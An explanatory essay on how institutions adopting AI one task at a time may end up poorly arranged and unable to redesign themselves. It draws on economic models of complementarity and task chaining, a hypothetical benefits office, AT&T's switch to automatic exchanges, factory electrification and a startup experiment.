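# Piecemeal automation and the ability to redesign whole institutions

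## What is the worry about automating an institution piece by piece?

Governments, hospitals, courts and large firms mostly adopt artificial intelligence (AI) one task at a time. A manager finds a job that software could do, compares the price of the software with the cost of the people now doing the job, and decides whether to buy it. Replacing one task or role with AI in this way, without reconsidering the rest of the institution, is called a piecemeal substitution. The worry is that many substitutions, each with a good case behind it, might together leave an institution badly arranged, and might also leave nobody able to rearrange it.

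A hypothetical benefits office shows how this could happen. A state government pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost their jobs, and a claim can pass through five units. Intake records who the claimant is and why their last job ended. Document check compares payslips and employers' letters with what the claimant said. The eligibility unit decides whether the claimant is legally entitled to the benefit. Payment calculates the amount, sends it, and recovers overpayments. Appeals rehears the case if the claimant or the former employer objects. Each unit has its own head, budget and targets, and over three years each buys an AI tool from a different vendor.

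All five purchases make sense, and American benefits agencies have made similar ones. Intake buys a chatbot that interviews claimants and fills in the form, because callers cannot get through. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) records that claimants in Florida and Wyoming reported telephone waits of eight hours or more during the pandemic, and that nearly three-quarters of states had launched chatbots by the middle of 2020. Document check buys a model that flags suspicious papers; Congress's auditor put fraud at 11 to 15 per cent of the unemployment benefits states paid in those years. The eligibility unit buys a tool trained on past decisions that recommends an outcome for each new claim. Hiring people instead would be slow, since a new adjudicator takes six to eight weeks to train and the training pulls experienced staff off their own claims. Wisconsin hired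 more than 1,300 people and still had 770,000 claims waiting. A model it trained with Google then helped it clear the backlog in a month.

The payment office buys software that flags amounts likely to be wrong. Blake writes in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, will eventually have to bear 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits. Nevada has spent about $1 million on software to find these errors, and West Virginia nearly $900,000. Finally, the appeals office buys a tool that reads the transcript of a hearing and recommends a decision. Nevada signed a $1 million contract with Google for one, which reportedly cuts the work on a case from several hours to five minutes.

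Targets explain a good deal of this. The US Department of Labor expects states to make 87 per cent of first payments within two or three weeks, so whoever runs a step has an obvious reason to want it faster. Some other mistakes have much milder consequences for an agency. Ho and colleagues report that states handled 45 per cent of their food-aid denials improperly in 2023, and the federal government does not penalise them for that.

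Given these facts, no head of unit has acted foolishly. None of them had any reason to ask whether the office should have five units.

### What a redesign would take

Suppose somebody does ask. The tax authority already holds most claimants' wages. If the office could fetch those figures when a person applies, it would have little need for a document check. It could pay simple claims the same day. Adjudicators could spend their time on disputed cases and telephone claimants before refusing them, which might prevent a fair number of appeals. The office might then need two units instead of five.

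Buying a sixth tool would not get the office there. It would have to change the application form, the eligibility tool, the payment schedule and the appeal rules together, and persuade the tax authority to open its records. If it abolished the document check alone, the eligibility tool would still need flags that no longer came. The whole system has to change, meaning the institution, with its rules, staff, software and data, and the outside parties whose work must fit with it. For the benefits office, those parties include employers, the tax authority, the federal government and now five vendors. A redesign changes several interdependent parts of a system together, as well as which parts the system has. The economist Avi Goldfarb draws a similar distinction in *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, an article from the IET, Britain's engineering institution. A "point solution"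 replaces a person with a machine within an existing workflow, while a "system solution" uses AI to create a new workflow.

A redesigner is an actor with the authority, knowledge and means to redesign a system while keeping its service running. It can be a person or a group, such as a minister with a capable department or a task force with powers delegated by a legislature.

Redesigning a whole institution requires authority over all the parts that have to change. The head of the benefits office can give orders to five units, but cannot rewrite state law or the conditions attached to federal money. Those conditions can conflict. Ho and colleagues describe federal rules that reserve benefit decisions for civil servants hired on merit, and other rules that direct states to outsource their technology.

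Redesigning a whole institution takes knowledge, above all architectural knowledge, which means knowing how the parts fit together and why. There is a lot to know in unemployment insurance, where assessing a claim can involve some 3,600 separate requirements. One employee of California's agency still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years there.

Redesigning a whole institution takes money and staff for more than one budget year. In 2017 the Department of Labor gave out $50 million in short-term grants to modernise state computer systems, when overhauling a single state's system was estimated to cost nearly that much.

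A redesign also has to keep the service running, because people who have just lost their wages cannot wait for the office to reopen. The redesigner has to run the old and new offices side by side or move claimants across in batches. Either approach requires people who understand both offices.

The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations, traces the problems of British digital services to five causes. These match this list fairly well. Leadership and structure relate to authority, measurement and talent to knowledge, and funding to money and staff.

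### The argument in six premises

With these terms in hand, the worry becomes an argument:

1. Institutions adopt AI through separate decisions, each about one task and each judged on its own costs and benefits.
2. The parts of an institution depend on one another, so choices that are good separately can be poor together.
3. Each substitution makes a later redesign costlier.
4. Substitution disperses or destroys the knowledge that a redesign needs.
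5. In the end no actor has the authority, knowledge and means to redesign the system.
6. That is a real loss, because such an actor existed or could have existed, and would have done good.

The steps do not follow automatically from one another. Costs can rise and knowledge can decline for years without exceeding what a determined government could manage, so premise 5 is a further claim. It also says a good deal about authority that premises 3 and 4 do not address. Premise 6 is partly about history, because AI has taken nothing away if nobody could ever have redesigned the benefits office. It is also partly about value, because the loss is no cause for regret if whoever had that power would have used it to cut off deserving claimants.

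This argument draws on several literatures, and writers who supplied one premise often had no interest in the others. The idea that adoption proceeds by separate decisions comes from inventories and reporting on what agencies buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government* counts 240 AI systems at the US Department of Justice, of which fewer than 5 per cent serve the whole department and almost 70 per cent serve a single bureau. An FBI analyst might use as many as seven of them on one case and reformat data by hand in between. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) suggests that states are adopting AI in the same way. Some are adding chatbots for questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, while Florida has budgeted for a check on food-aid eligibility and New Hampshire is working with Google on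 the form for unemployment claims. The premise concerns how agencies adopt AI more than how widely they do so. Adoption is still uneven, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal use has sped up but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

The economics of organisation claims that good choices can combine badly. The claim rests on complementarity, which means that each of two changes is worth more if the other is also made. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a firm in which AI improves one decision and so disrupts a second that has to match it, unless the tasks are separable or the two decision-makers talk to each other. In the benefits office, the trouble might start with the reason a claimant gives for leaving a job. Intake clerks used to write a paragraph about it.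 The chatbot records one of nine codes, which is quicker for intake but leaves the adjudicator without the detail that used to settle hard cases. *Power and Prediction*, a book by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans, gives the example of schools, where an AI that tailors lessons to each pupil adds little as long as a curriculum fixed by age keeps everything else the same.

The premise about rising costs comes from research on path dependence, the way present arrangements depend on the order of earlier events. Ann Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center in Washington, recalls that many agencies made uneven early choices about cloud computing and became tied to single vendors, which still limits them. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) makes the point more formally with a model of workers' skills. In the model, a firm whose staff have few of the skills needed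 to work with AI designs jobs around the machine, those jobs teach the staff little, and the firm then has even less reason to design them differently. In the benefits office, every tool brings a contract, a data format and a set of habits, all of which a redesigner would have to undo.

The distinction between knowing a part and knowing how the parts fit together comes from organisation studies. The corresponding worry about AI is that the people who know how the parts fit together will leave without anyone writing down what they knew. When the last intake clerk leaves, for example, the institution may no longer know why its form asks for the date of the last shift as well as the last payday. A narrower kind of knowledge was missing in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to set hours of home care. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, told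 Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff" who could explain how it worked. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a related mechanism, in which automation improves present performance but gradually reduces the capacity to do something different later.

Premise 5 draws on two bodies of work. The first is the study of government, including political scientists' work on veto players, the actors whose consent a change requires. It also includes the UK government review, with its blunt remark that "Fragmentation is a feature of the system", and *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026), a study of an airport that lacks its own technical expertise and so depends on the vendors it is locked into. The second is writing on the risks of advanced AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*,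 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that many small shifts, driven by local incentives, could weaken the means by which societies correct their course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise considers how reasonable acts of delegation might together weaken the institutions through which people revise their arrangements. Both works are about whole civilisations, but a benefits office could lose whoever is able to redesign it without any change on that scale.

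Premise 6 has no dedicated literature, so its defenders have to point to redesigns that worked. The UK government review names some candidates, including the EU Settlement Scheme, for which the Home Office worked with the tax and welfare departments to automate residency checks for more than six million people. Lewis's cloud example supports the argument, but she would disagree with it at about this point. She holds that AI does not require governments to design an entirely new institutional model in advance, and that strengthening the basics is better.

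### Bad, hard to change, or beyond anyone's power to change

Three claims about an institution are easy to confuse: that it is bad, that it is hard to change, and that nobody is able to change it. Any one of these could be true of the benefits office without the other two being true.

If the chatbot asks a confusing question about severance pay and thousands of people answer it wrongly, the office is doing harm, but the head of intake could have the question reworded by Friday. The payment unit might run without a fault on a forty-year-old program that would take years to replace, but then nobody has much reason to replace it. The redesign around tax records would also be slow and expensive, but the governor, the legislature and the federal government could still do it if they all agreed to it, paid for it and ran two offices side by side for three years.

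An institution can also be unable to make a change that would take little work. Suppose it needs to add a tenth code to its nine codes for leaving a job. One vendor's contract fixes the list, a federal rule defines the categories, and the only employee who knew why the two differ has retired. The work might take a week, but there may be no one who both can order it and knows what to order.

The claims that a system is bad, that it is hard to change and that nobody can change it need different evidence. The finding that states handled 45 per cent of food-aid denials improperly is evidence about whether a system is bad. The UK government estimated that legacy systems, meaning old computer systems that are costly or risky to maintain and hard to replace, made up 28 per cent of central departments' systems in 2024. That estimate is evidence about how hard change is. Anyone who claims that nobody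 can change a system has to show what the governor, the legislature, the federal department, the courts and the vendors each lack, and why they could not get it, and then show the same for any coalition they might plausibly form.

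## Can sensible separate decisions add up to a worse system?

Sensible separate decisions can add up to a worse system in two senses. An office can end up worse than it was before it bought any automation. It can also improve but fall well short of what it could have become, which is harder to notice because the report on each purchase will be favourable.

### Changes that are worth more together

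Take an institution that could make two changes, A and B, and write f for the value it then produces. The changes are complements if

f(both) − f(A only) > f(B only) − f(neither)

The left side is what B adds once A is in place, and the right side is what B adds on its own. Rearranging the terms gives the same inequality with A and B exchanged, so if A makes B more valuable, B also makes A more valuable. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why firms leaving mass production took up advanced equipment and new forms of organisation together. Their method suits institutions because it does not require quantities to vary smoothly, and a benefits office either has a document check or does not.

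Suppose the benefits office is worth 10 now. Change A fetches wage records from the tax authority, and change B abolishes the document check. The office is worth 9 with A alone, because it pays for the link and still runs the check. It is worth 6 with B alone, because nobody verifies anything, and 13 with both. A manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will reject each one and stay at 10. Mathematicians call this a local optimum, a point where every small move makes things worse although a better point exists further off.

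Complementarity does not always cause this. The manager gets stuck only because each change lowers the value when made alone. If A alone had raised the value to 11, the manager would have kept it, found that B was now worth adding, and reached 13 one step at a time.

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, apply the idea to Japan. Companies elsewhere that copied a single Japanese practice often gained little, while some that adopted many at about the same time did well. This is an interpretation, not a test, and a company willing to adopt many practices at once probably differs from its rivals in other ways. Their account of why reform fails is more useful for the benefits office. Even managers who know exactly which arrangement would be better may have to reach it in stages. Performance may be much worse until the last stage is complete, and the people in charge may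 lose their nerve halfway and cancel the reform.

### Fixing one fault while others remain

When one fault in a system can't be fixed, at least for now, fixing others can make the system worse. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, showed that when one of the conditions for the best possible outcome can't be met, meeting the rest is in general no longer the best course. The usual example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes. Monopoly pushes output below the ideal level, but free use of the air pushes it back up, so the two faults partly offset each other. If a court breaks up the monopoly and nobody taxes the smoke, prices fall, output rises, and the public may lose more from dirty air than it gains from cheaper goods.

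The benefits office could run into the same problem. An eight-hour telephone queue is a fault, but it also limits how many claims reach the office's small team of overstretched adjudicators. A chatbot ends the queue, and twice as many claims arrive each day. If the office cannot hire more adjudicators and still has to meet its deadline for first payments, they have half as long for each claim and will wrongly refuse more people. Whether the public gains depends on how many claimants used to give up on the telephone and how many the adjudicators now refuse by mistake.

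Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that nobody can assume fixing one fault will help while others remain, but it is not an argument for leaving faults alone. It also applies to people who redesign whole institutions. A governor who rebuilds the whole office but cannot change the federal rules is correcting only some of the faults, and could make matters worse for the same reason.

### Automating first and redesigning later

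The order of changes can matter even when every step is an improvement. Suppose the benefits office plans ten years at a time. The invented figures below show the total value, in millions of dollars, of running the office each way for ten years. The redesign is the one built around tax records.

| What the office does | Value before changeover | Changeover cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old process | 10 | none | 10 |
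| Automates intake | 12 | none | 12 |
| Automates intake and document checking | 14 | none | 14 |
| Redesigns, without automation | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| Redesigns, then fits automation to the new process | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Automates both steps, then redesigns | 20 | 8 | 12 |

An office that always takes the best next step will automate intake first, because that raises the value from 10 to 12, while a redesign would raise it only to 11. Automating document checking then raises it to 14. When somebody proposes the redesign at the next planning round, the new process would still produce 20, but the changeover would now subtract 8, leaving 12. The office is right to turn the proposal down, even though the redesign would have been an improvement before the automation.

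Before changeover costs, redesign adds 3 to the old process (13 less 10) and 6 to the automated one (20 less 14), so automation has doubled the value of redesign. The redesign is defeated here because automation has also quadrupled the cost of changing over, not because of complementarity. If that cost were below 6, the office should still redesign. The argument therefore holds only if automation raises the cost of redesign by more than it raises the benefit. Whether it does so in practice is a question about lock-in, the state in which leaving an arrangement costs more than it gains.

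The office's value has risen from 10 to 14. It has lost the further gain from 14 to 18, but that loss doesn't appear in any budget.

### Why would anyone automate first?

A single owner who could see the whole table would compare 18 with 14 and redesign first. Interdependent tasks therefore lead to the bad result only when combined with short-term thinking, divided ownership, or ignorance of the better design.

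Someone who looks only one decision ahead buys the chatbot, because 12 is more than 11. An official who expects to leave the job before the fitted automation arrives has good reason to look no further. Such short-term thinking is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, since a treasury or legislature with a longer horizon can fund the changeover in advance, if it controls all the parts that have to change.

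Divided ownership can produce the same result even when everyone is patient and well informed. The redesign abolishes the document check, so the head of the unit that does the checking will oppose it. In a firm, the owner could use some of the extra 4 to compensate whoever loses. A public agency can seldom pay an official to close a unit, and the tax authority may gain nothing from opening its records.

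Divided ownership can also leave the office worse off than before. The chatbot's nine codes for leaving a job might make intake better off by 2 and the adjudicators worse off by 3. The head of intake would still buy the chatbot, because their targets cover only intake.

Ignorance is different because it partly excuses automating piece by piece. Nobody has run the redesigned office, so the figure of 20 is a forecast. Suppose the forecast is right with probability p, and a failed redesign leaves an office worth 8. The owner should redesign first only if 18p + 8(1 − p) > 14, which means p must be above 0.6. An owner who thinks the plan has a 50% chance of working should therefore automate piece by piece, even if they are far-sighted.

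In a market, competition might correct the mistake, since a firm that redesigned first would earn 18 and could undercut rivals earning 14. But claimants cannot take their claims to another state's office, so the office does not face that competition. The pressure may be weak even among firms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that early implementations often become industry norms although better ones exist, and suggest that AI service pricing is arguably an example.

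### When AI makes one decision less predictable

None of this is specific to AI, since a typewriter or a database could have had the same effect as the chatbot. However, several recent models add mechanisms that depend on how AI changes a decision or a task.

*Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024), the published version of a 2021 paper, starts from the fact that better prediction makes a decision vary more. A retailer might have one team that recommends products and another that stocks them. Without AI, the first team recommends the bestseller to everybody. This is the right product for a fraction ρ of customers, and the second team always knows what to stock. With AI, the first team recommends the right product to each customer. The second team cannot see the recommendations, so its best choice is still to stock the bestseller, which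 now matches the recommendation only a fraction ρ of the time.

In the model, a right recommendation is worth α by itself, and stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ by itself. The two together, in a tightly integrated firm, are worth β, which is more than α + γ. Modularity, the degree to which parts can work and change separately, is a number m between 0 and 1. The firm's expected return is then:

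- without AI: m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ
- with AI: m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ
- with AI, and messages between the teams at a cost c each: m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c

Taking α = 4, γ = 2, β = 10, ρ = ½ and c = 1 as an illustration gives these returns:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully modular firm (m = 1) | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Fully integrated firm (m = 0) | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |

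The modular firm gains from the tool straight away, because a mismatch in the warehouse does not spoil a good recommendation. But it gives up synergy and never gets above 5.5. The integrated firm gains nothing from the tool alone, and it would gain nothing from messages alone, because without AI there is never any news to send. The tool and messages together add 4.5. A manager at the integrated firm who carefully tested the tool alone would therefore conclude that it was useless.

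Agrawal and colleagues compare Amazon with Stitch Fix, a company that chooses clothes for its customers and mails them. An Amazon customer may well buy an imperfect match if it is in stock, but a Stitch Fix customer who receives the wrong shirt sends it back, so the firm has bought and shipped it without making a sale.

The two teams in this model share one objective, and they decline the AI when matching matters more than the recommendation (γ greater than α). If the firm instead pays the first team only for accurate recommendations, that team can adopt the tool even when doing so hurts the firm. In the fully modular firm, with the values swapped so that α = 2 and γ = 4, adoption raises the team's own contribution from 1 to 2 but lowers the firm's total from 5 to 4. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately leave such incentives out, but a benefits office with separate targets for each unit has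 them.

### When one weak task spoils the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the product's quality depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, so one bad task ruins the product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker has more time for the others. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

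A made-up example shows how managers deciding separately can reject machines that are worth buying together. A job has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. The product is worth 100 times the three qualities multiplied together, so a worker who splits the day equally produces 3.7. A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.9 lets the worker spend half a day on each of the others, which raises the value to 22.5. Adding a machine of the same quality for a second task lets the worker spend the whole day on the third, which raises the value to 81. If each machine costs 20, the value after costs is 2.5 with one machine, less than the original 3.7, and 41 with both. Two managers who each have the budget for one machine and decide separately would both choose not to buy.

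Here the separate decisions lead to too little automation, which is not quite the problem that worries people about piecemeal substitution. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. Firms that know this can buy packages of tools, but that is still some way from redesigning the institution.

A related result suggests that postponing a redesign often does little harm. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models where one job ends and the next begins. When technology changes smoothly, the best boundary moves, but the gain from moving the actual boundary to match is usually second order, meaning roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them. If a boundary is a tenth of a unit out of place, the loss might be a hundredth. This supports managers who leave the organisation chart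 alone after each purchase. Over a long period, however, ten such shifts in the same direction without any adjustment produce a hundred times the loss of one. Gans also finds that jobs split abruptly, rather than changing smoothly, when machines have standardised interfaces, meaning fixed forms for passing work in and out.

### When a step's neighbours decide who does it

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person then checks only the last one. If AI fails at any step in the chain, the worker has to start the chain again. The worker's expected time on a chain is therefore the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

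One of their examples has three steps, with costs in units of a worker's time:

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's attempt | AI succeeds | Expected cost with AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A firm that considers each step separately gives steps 1 and 2 to people and step 3 to AI, at a cost of 35.4. Having AI do all three steps as a chain costs 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI fails about three in four attempts at the chain, but each failure requires only one short check. The cheaper arrangement therefore gives step 2 to AI, even though people do that step better.

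The firm could not have found this by changing one step at a time. Handing only step 1 to AI raises the cost from 35.4 to 36.8, and handing over only step 2 raises it to 39.8. The arrangement that looked sensible is a local optimum, so the firm has to change two steps at once to improve on it.

The order of the work matters too. In another example, AI does two of the firm's steps fairly well and two badly. If they alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, but if the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both, with one check. In the benefits office, a different unit checks the output of each of the five vendors' tools, so no chain of AI steps can form across units.

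Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which jobs and wages are fixed and the firm chooses only which tasks to give to AI, from a long run, in which it also redesigns the jobs. Broad jobs are expensive because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills even when the task needs few of them, as a university does while a professor wipes the board. Narrow jobs require hand-offs, which take time. AI reduces the skill and time that many tasks need, but it can also make hand-offs quicker, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

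It does predict that the best arrangement will change in jumps as AI improves. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. The firm then hands the easier step to AI, and at about 0.92 the best choice becomes having AI do both steps in a chain. An institution would therefore need to be able to rearrange itself repeatedly, since a single good redesign might not last.

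### What the data show

Demirer and colleagues test three short-run predictions, because too little time has passed for firms to have redrawn many jobs. Their main dataset is O*NET, an American catalogue of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They identify which tasks AI performs using an Anthropic index that matches conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to O*NET tasks. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, propose one. They also use 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had recorded the order. These steps had no AI labels, so Demirer and colleagues gave each one the label of the most similar O*NET task.

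The model predicts that the steps AI does will be next to each other. AI steps do occur in longer runs than in random reshufflings of the same data, averaging 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. The runs are short, though, and the test is fairly weak, because adjacent tasks tend to be similar and AI may simply be good at both.

The test of neighbours, which compares similar tasks in different occupations, deals with that objection better. A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task just before or after it is too. The figure falls to between 4 and 6 points with controls for the type of occupation or work, and whether AI does a task two places away then makes no clear difference. There were too few suitable cases to repeat this test on the business processes.

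The last prediction is that AI will do less of the work where the steps it could do are scattered. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering is associated with an AI share that is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. There is no clear effect in O*NET. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the order of the O*NET tasks, which had to be estimated with a language model. That is plausible, but the business-process data also have a weakness, because their labels are borrowed.

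The study reports all these results as associations, not as proof of cause. They cover what people ask a chatbot to do, and few of those people were deciding how an institution should run. The study also did not compare an office that automated step by step with one that redesigned first. An experiment on startups comes closer to that comparison. It varied only what founders learned about reorganising production around AI.

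### What the models leave out

The models allow little of the redesign that the benefits office needs. Demirer and colleagues hold the set of steps fixed, so their firm can automate a document check or give it to someone else, but cannot drop it as unnecessary. For the choices they do allow, they show that a computer can find the cheapest short-run arrangement quickly and approximate the cheapest long-run one as closely as desired. Both calculations require knowing how long every step takes and how often AI gets it right, including in arrangements that nobody has tried.

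The chaining model does not include lost knowledge among the firm's costs. An automated step "demands no skill of anyone", and the firm saves the clerk's wages regardless of what else the departing clerk knew.

The models also leave out politics. They calculate the best arrangement for a single firm whose parts all comply with it. In the benefits example, the tax authority can refuse to share its records, and the head of document checking can ask the legislature to save the unit.

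## What has happened when organisations automated one task at a time?

The models show how separate decisions could go wrong, but they need checking against real organisations. One of the best documented cases is the American telephone company AT&T, which took almost a century to replace its operators with machines.

### AT&T and its telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why the change took so long. AT&T was the largest company in the United States, had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so it didn't depend on outside vendors. It also had a strong reason to automate, because operators made up more than half of its workforce by the 1920s.

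Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and AT&T had built the rest of its business around them. They timed calls and wrote the tickets that the company used for billing. They also looked up numbers, sorted out misdirected calls and helped in emergencies. In cities with several exchanges, a telephone number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, which callers could tell an operator but could not dial. AT&T's prices, which regulators had to approve, also reflected the fact that operators' wages were its main variable cost.

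A machine that only connected calls would therefore have left a lot undone. AT&T solved the numbering problem by putting letters next to the digits on the dial, so callers could spell out a short prefix for the exchange. Its engineers built switchboards that let manual and automatic exchanges pass calls to each other. Local companies rewired their exchanges, sometimes put up new buildings, and hired temporary operators whose jobs would end on the day of the changeover. They also had to issue new telephones and directories and teach the public to dial, using newspapers, radio, cinema previews and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the operator's work themselves.

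Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to compare American cities before and after their changeovers, concentrating on those with up to 100,000 people. The number of operators fell by nearly half, and total employment in the telephone industry fell by about 30 per cent. Meanwhile the industry employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers. Many operators stayed on because somebody still had to handle long-distance, information and emergency calls.

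The difficulty of reorganising does not explain the whole century-long delay. For much of the first 30 years, the machines were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. After 1919 the main cause of delay was probably the size of the market. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can be paired in more than a billion ways. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in big cities, where automation saved the most, while small towns had little to gain from converting. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. State-run telephone services in Britain and Australia also took more than 60 years from their first automatic exchange to their last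 manual one, so AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly does not seem to explain the delay.

Unlike the benefits office, AT&T waited to automate the task until it could also change the things that depended on it. Its history supports the idea that automating a single task can bring little benefit on its own, but it cannot show what happens when an organisation goes ahead without the other changes.

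AT&T's conversion of its exchanges shows that an organisation can redesign a very large system while keeping the service running. AT&T developed a standard procedure, converted one exchange at a time, and learned something from each changeover that helped with the next. It did this without complete authority, since it had to persuade its local companies' managers and get regulators to approve new prices.

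At least one public body has reorganised itself around automation too. When the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, computerised tax return processing in the 1960s, it introduced a new system of taxpayer numbers and moved work from branches to central offices. Feigenbaum and Gross quote a 1964 government report that found the change required a review of "the total functions and organization of the entire IRS".

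Plenty of automation requires no wider redesign. Feigenbaum and Gross give washing machines and shop robots that scan shelves for missing stock as examples. These replace labour in tasks that barely affect any others, so a manager who buys such a robot loses little by not rethinking the whole shop.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Factory owners did roughly what the benefits office did, so their history is a better test of what happens afterwards. The economic historian Paul David told it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when companies had spent heavily on computers but economists could find little resulting gain in the productivity figures.

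In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to arrange machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and keep a whole shaft turning even if they needed only one machine on it. When electric motors arrived, many owners kept this layout. They put in a motor to drive each group of machines and left the shafts and belts in place. This saved some power, but the factory worked much as before.

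The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the others. In 1900 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing then accelerated sharply in the 1920s. David reported that the growth in motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. This is a correlation, and other things changed in that decade too, but the timing is consistent with gains from reorganising factories.

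David argues that the delay occurred because owners had little reason to knock down steam-age factories they had already paid for and could still use. Reorganisation went fastest in growing industries, which were putting up new factories anyway.

This is evidence against the idea that piecemeal substitution traps an organisation permanently. Owners who had fitted motors to the old shafts, or their successors and competitors, eventually adopted the better layout. They were held back mostly by investments made before electrification, and there is little sign that the early motors prolonged the delay. The motors may have helped by giving engineers experience with electricity. But about 40 years, longer than most people's careers, passed between the first central power stations and the productivity gains of the 1920s.

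There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to a government. First, a manufacturer could build a new plant on an empty site and close the old one when the new one was ready, and if it did not, a competitor might. Governments have fewer chances to start again. Second, historians study electrification partly because it eventually succeeded. An organisation that automated one task, never reorganised and got by for decades would interest them much less, so the famous cases probably overstate how often reorganisation follows.

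### An experiment with startups

We can't know what the same factories would have done if somebody had shown their owners the better layout in 1900, but an experiment on AI comes fairly close to testing the equivalent for startups. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 startups from around the world that had joined a three-month training programme.

According to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, every company received the same technology, about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, along with three hours of technical training a week. Each also attended a one-hour weekly workshop, and the content of these workshops differed between two groups. The 260 companies in the control group learned standard lessons about starting a business, such as how to identify customers and test an idea,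 while the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

One example is FazeShift, which collects payments owed to businesses. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes the usual process as eight steps, with clerks copying information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. Giving a clerk a tool that drafts the emails would speed up one step. FazeShift instead had AI carry out the whole sequence and left the exceptions to people. Another example, the presentation company Gamma, let a single product manager release features that would once have needed a designer, an engineer and a tester. Gamma also had to create a new task, checking that the AI's changes were improvements.

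The companies that saw these examples did better on most measures:

| Outcome | Companies shown the examples, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gained paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
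| Demand for labour | No change |

These are large effects for an hour a week. However, the revenue gains were largest among companies at the 90th percentile and above, and only about a third of the startups had any revenue when they joined. A typical company may therefore have gained much less than the average, which was 1.9 times as much revenue.

The experiment also tested the effect of information about reorganising, which is slightly different from the effect of reorganising itself. Both groups could arrange their work however they liked. The companies that saw the examples found more uses for AI and put more of them into product development and strategy, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from using AI more and how much from arranging the work better. Kim and colleagues estimate that each additional use raised revenue by 26 per cent. That estimate assumes that the workshops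 affected revenue only through the number of uses, which is in tension with the view that the arrangement of work also matters.

The measurements covered only about ten weeks and relied partly on the companies' own weekly reports, although two people independently checked each reported use of AI. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary written with AI assistance, objects that the researchers counted completed tasks but did not measure errors or quality. A company could therefore finish 12 per cent more tasks but do some of them worse, and one of the startups had replaced a part-time designer with AI, apparently without anyone reviewing the results.

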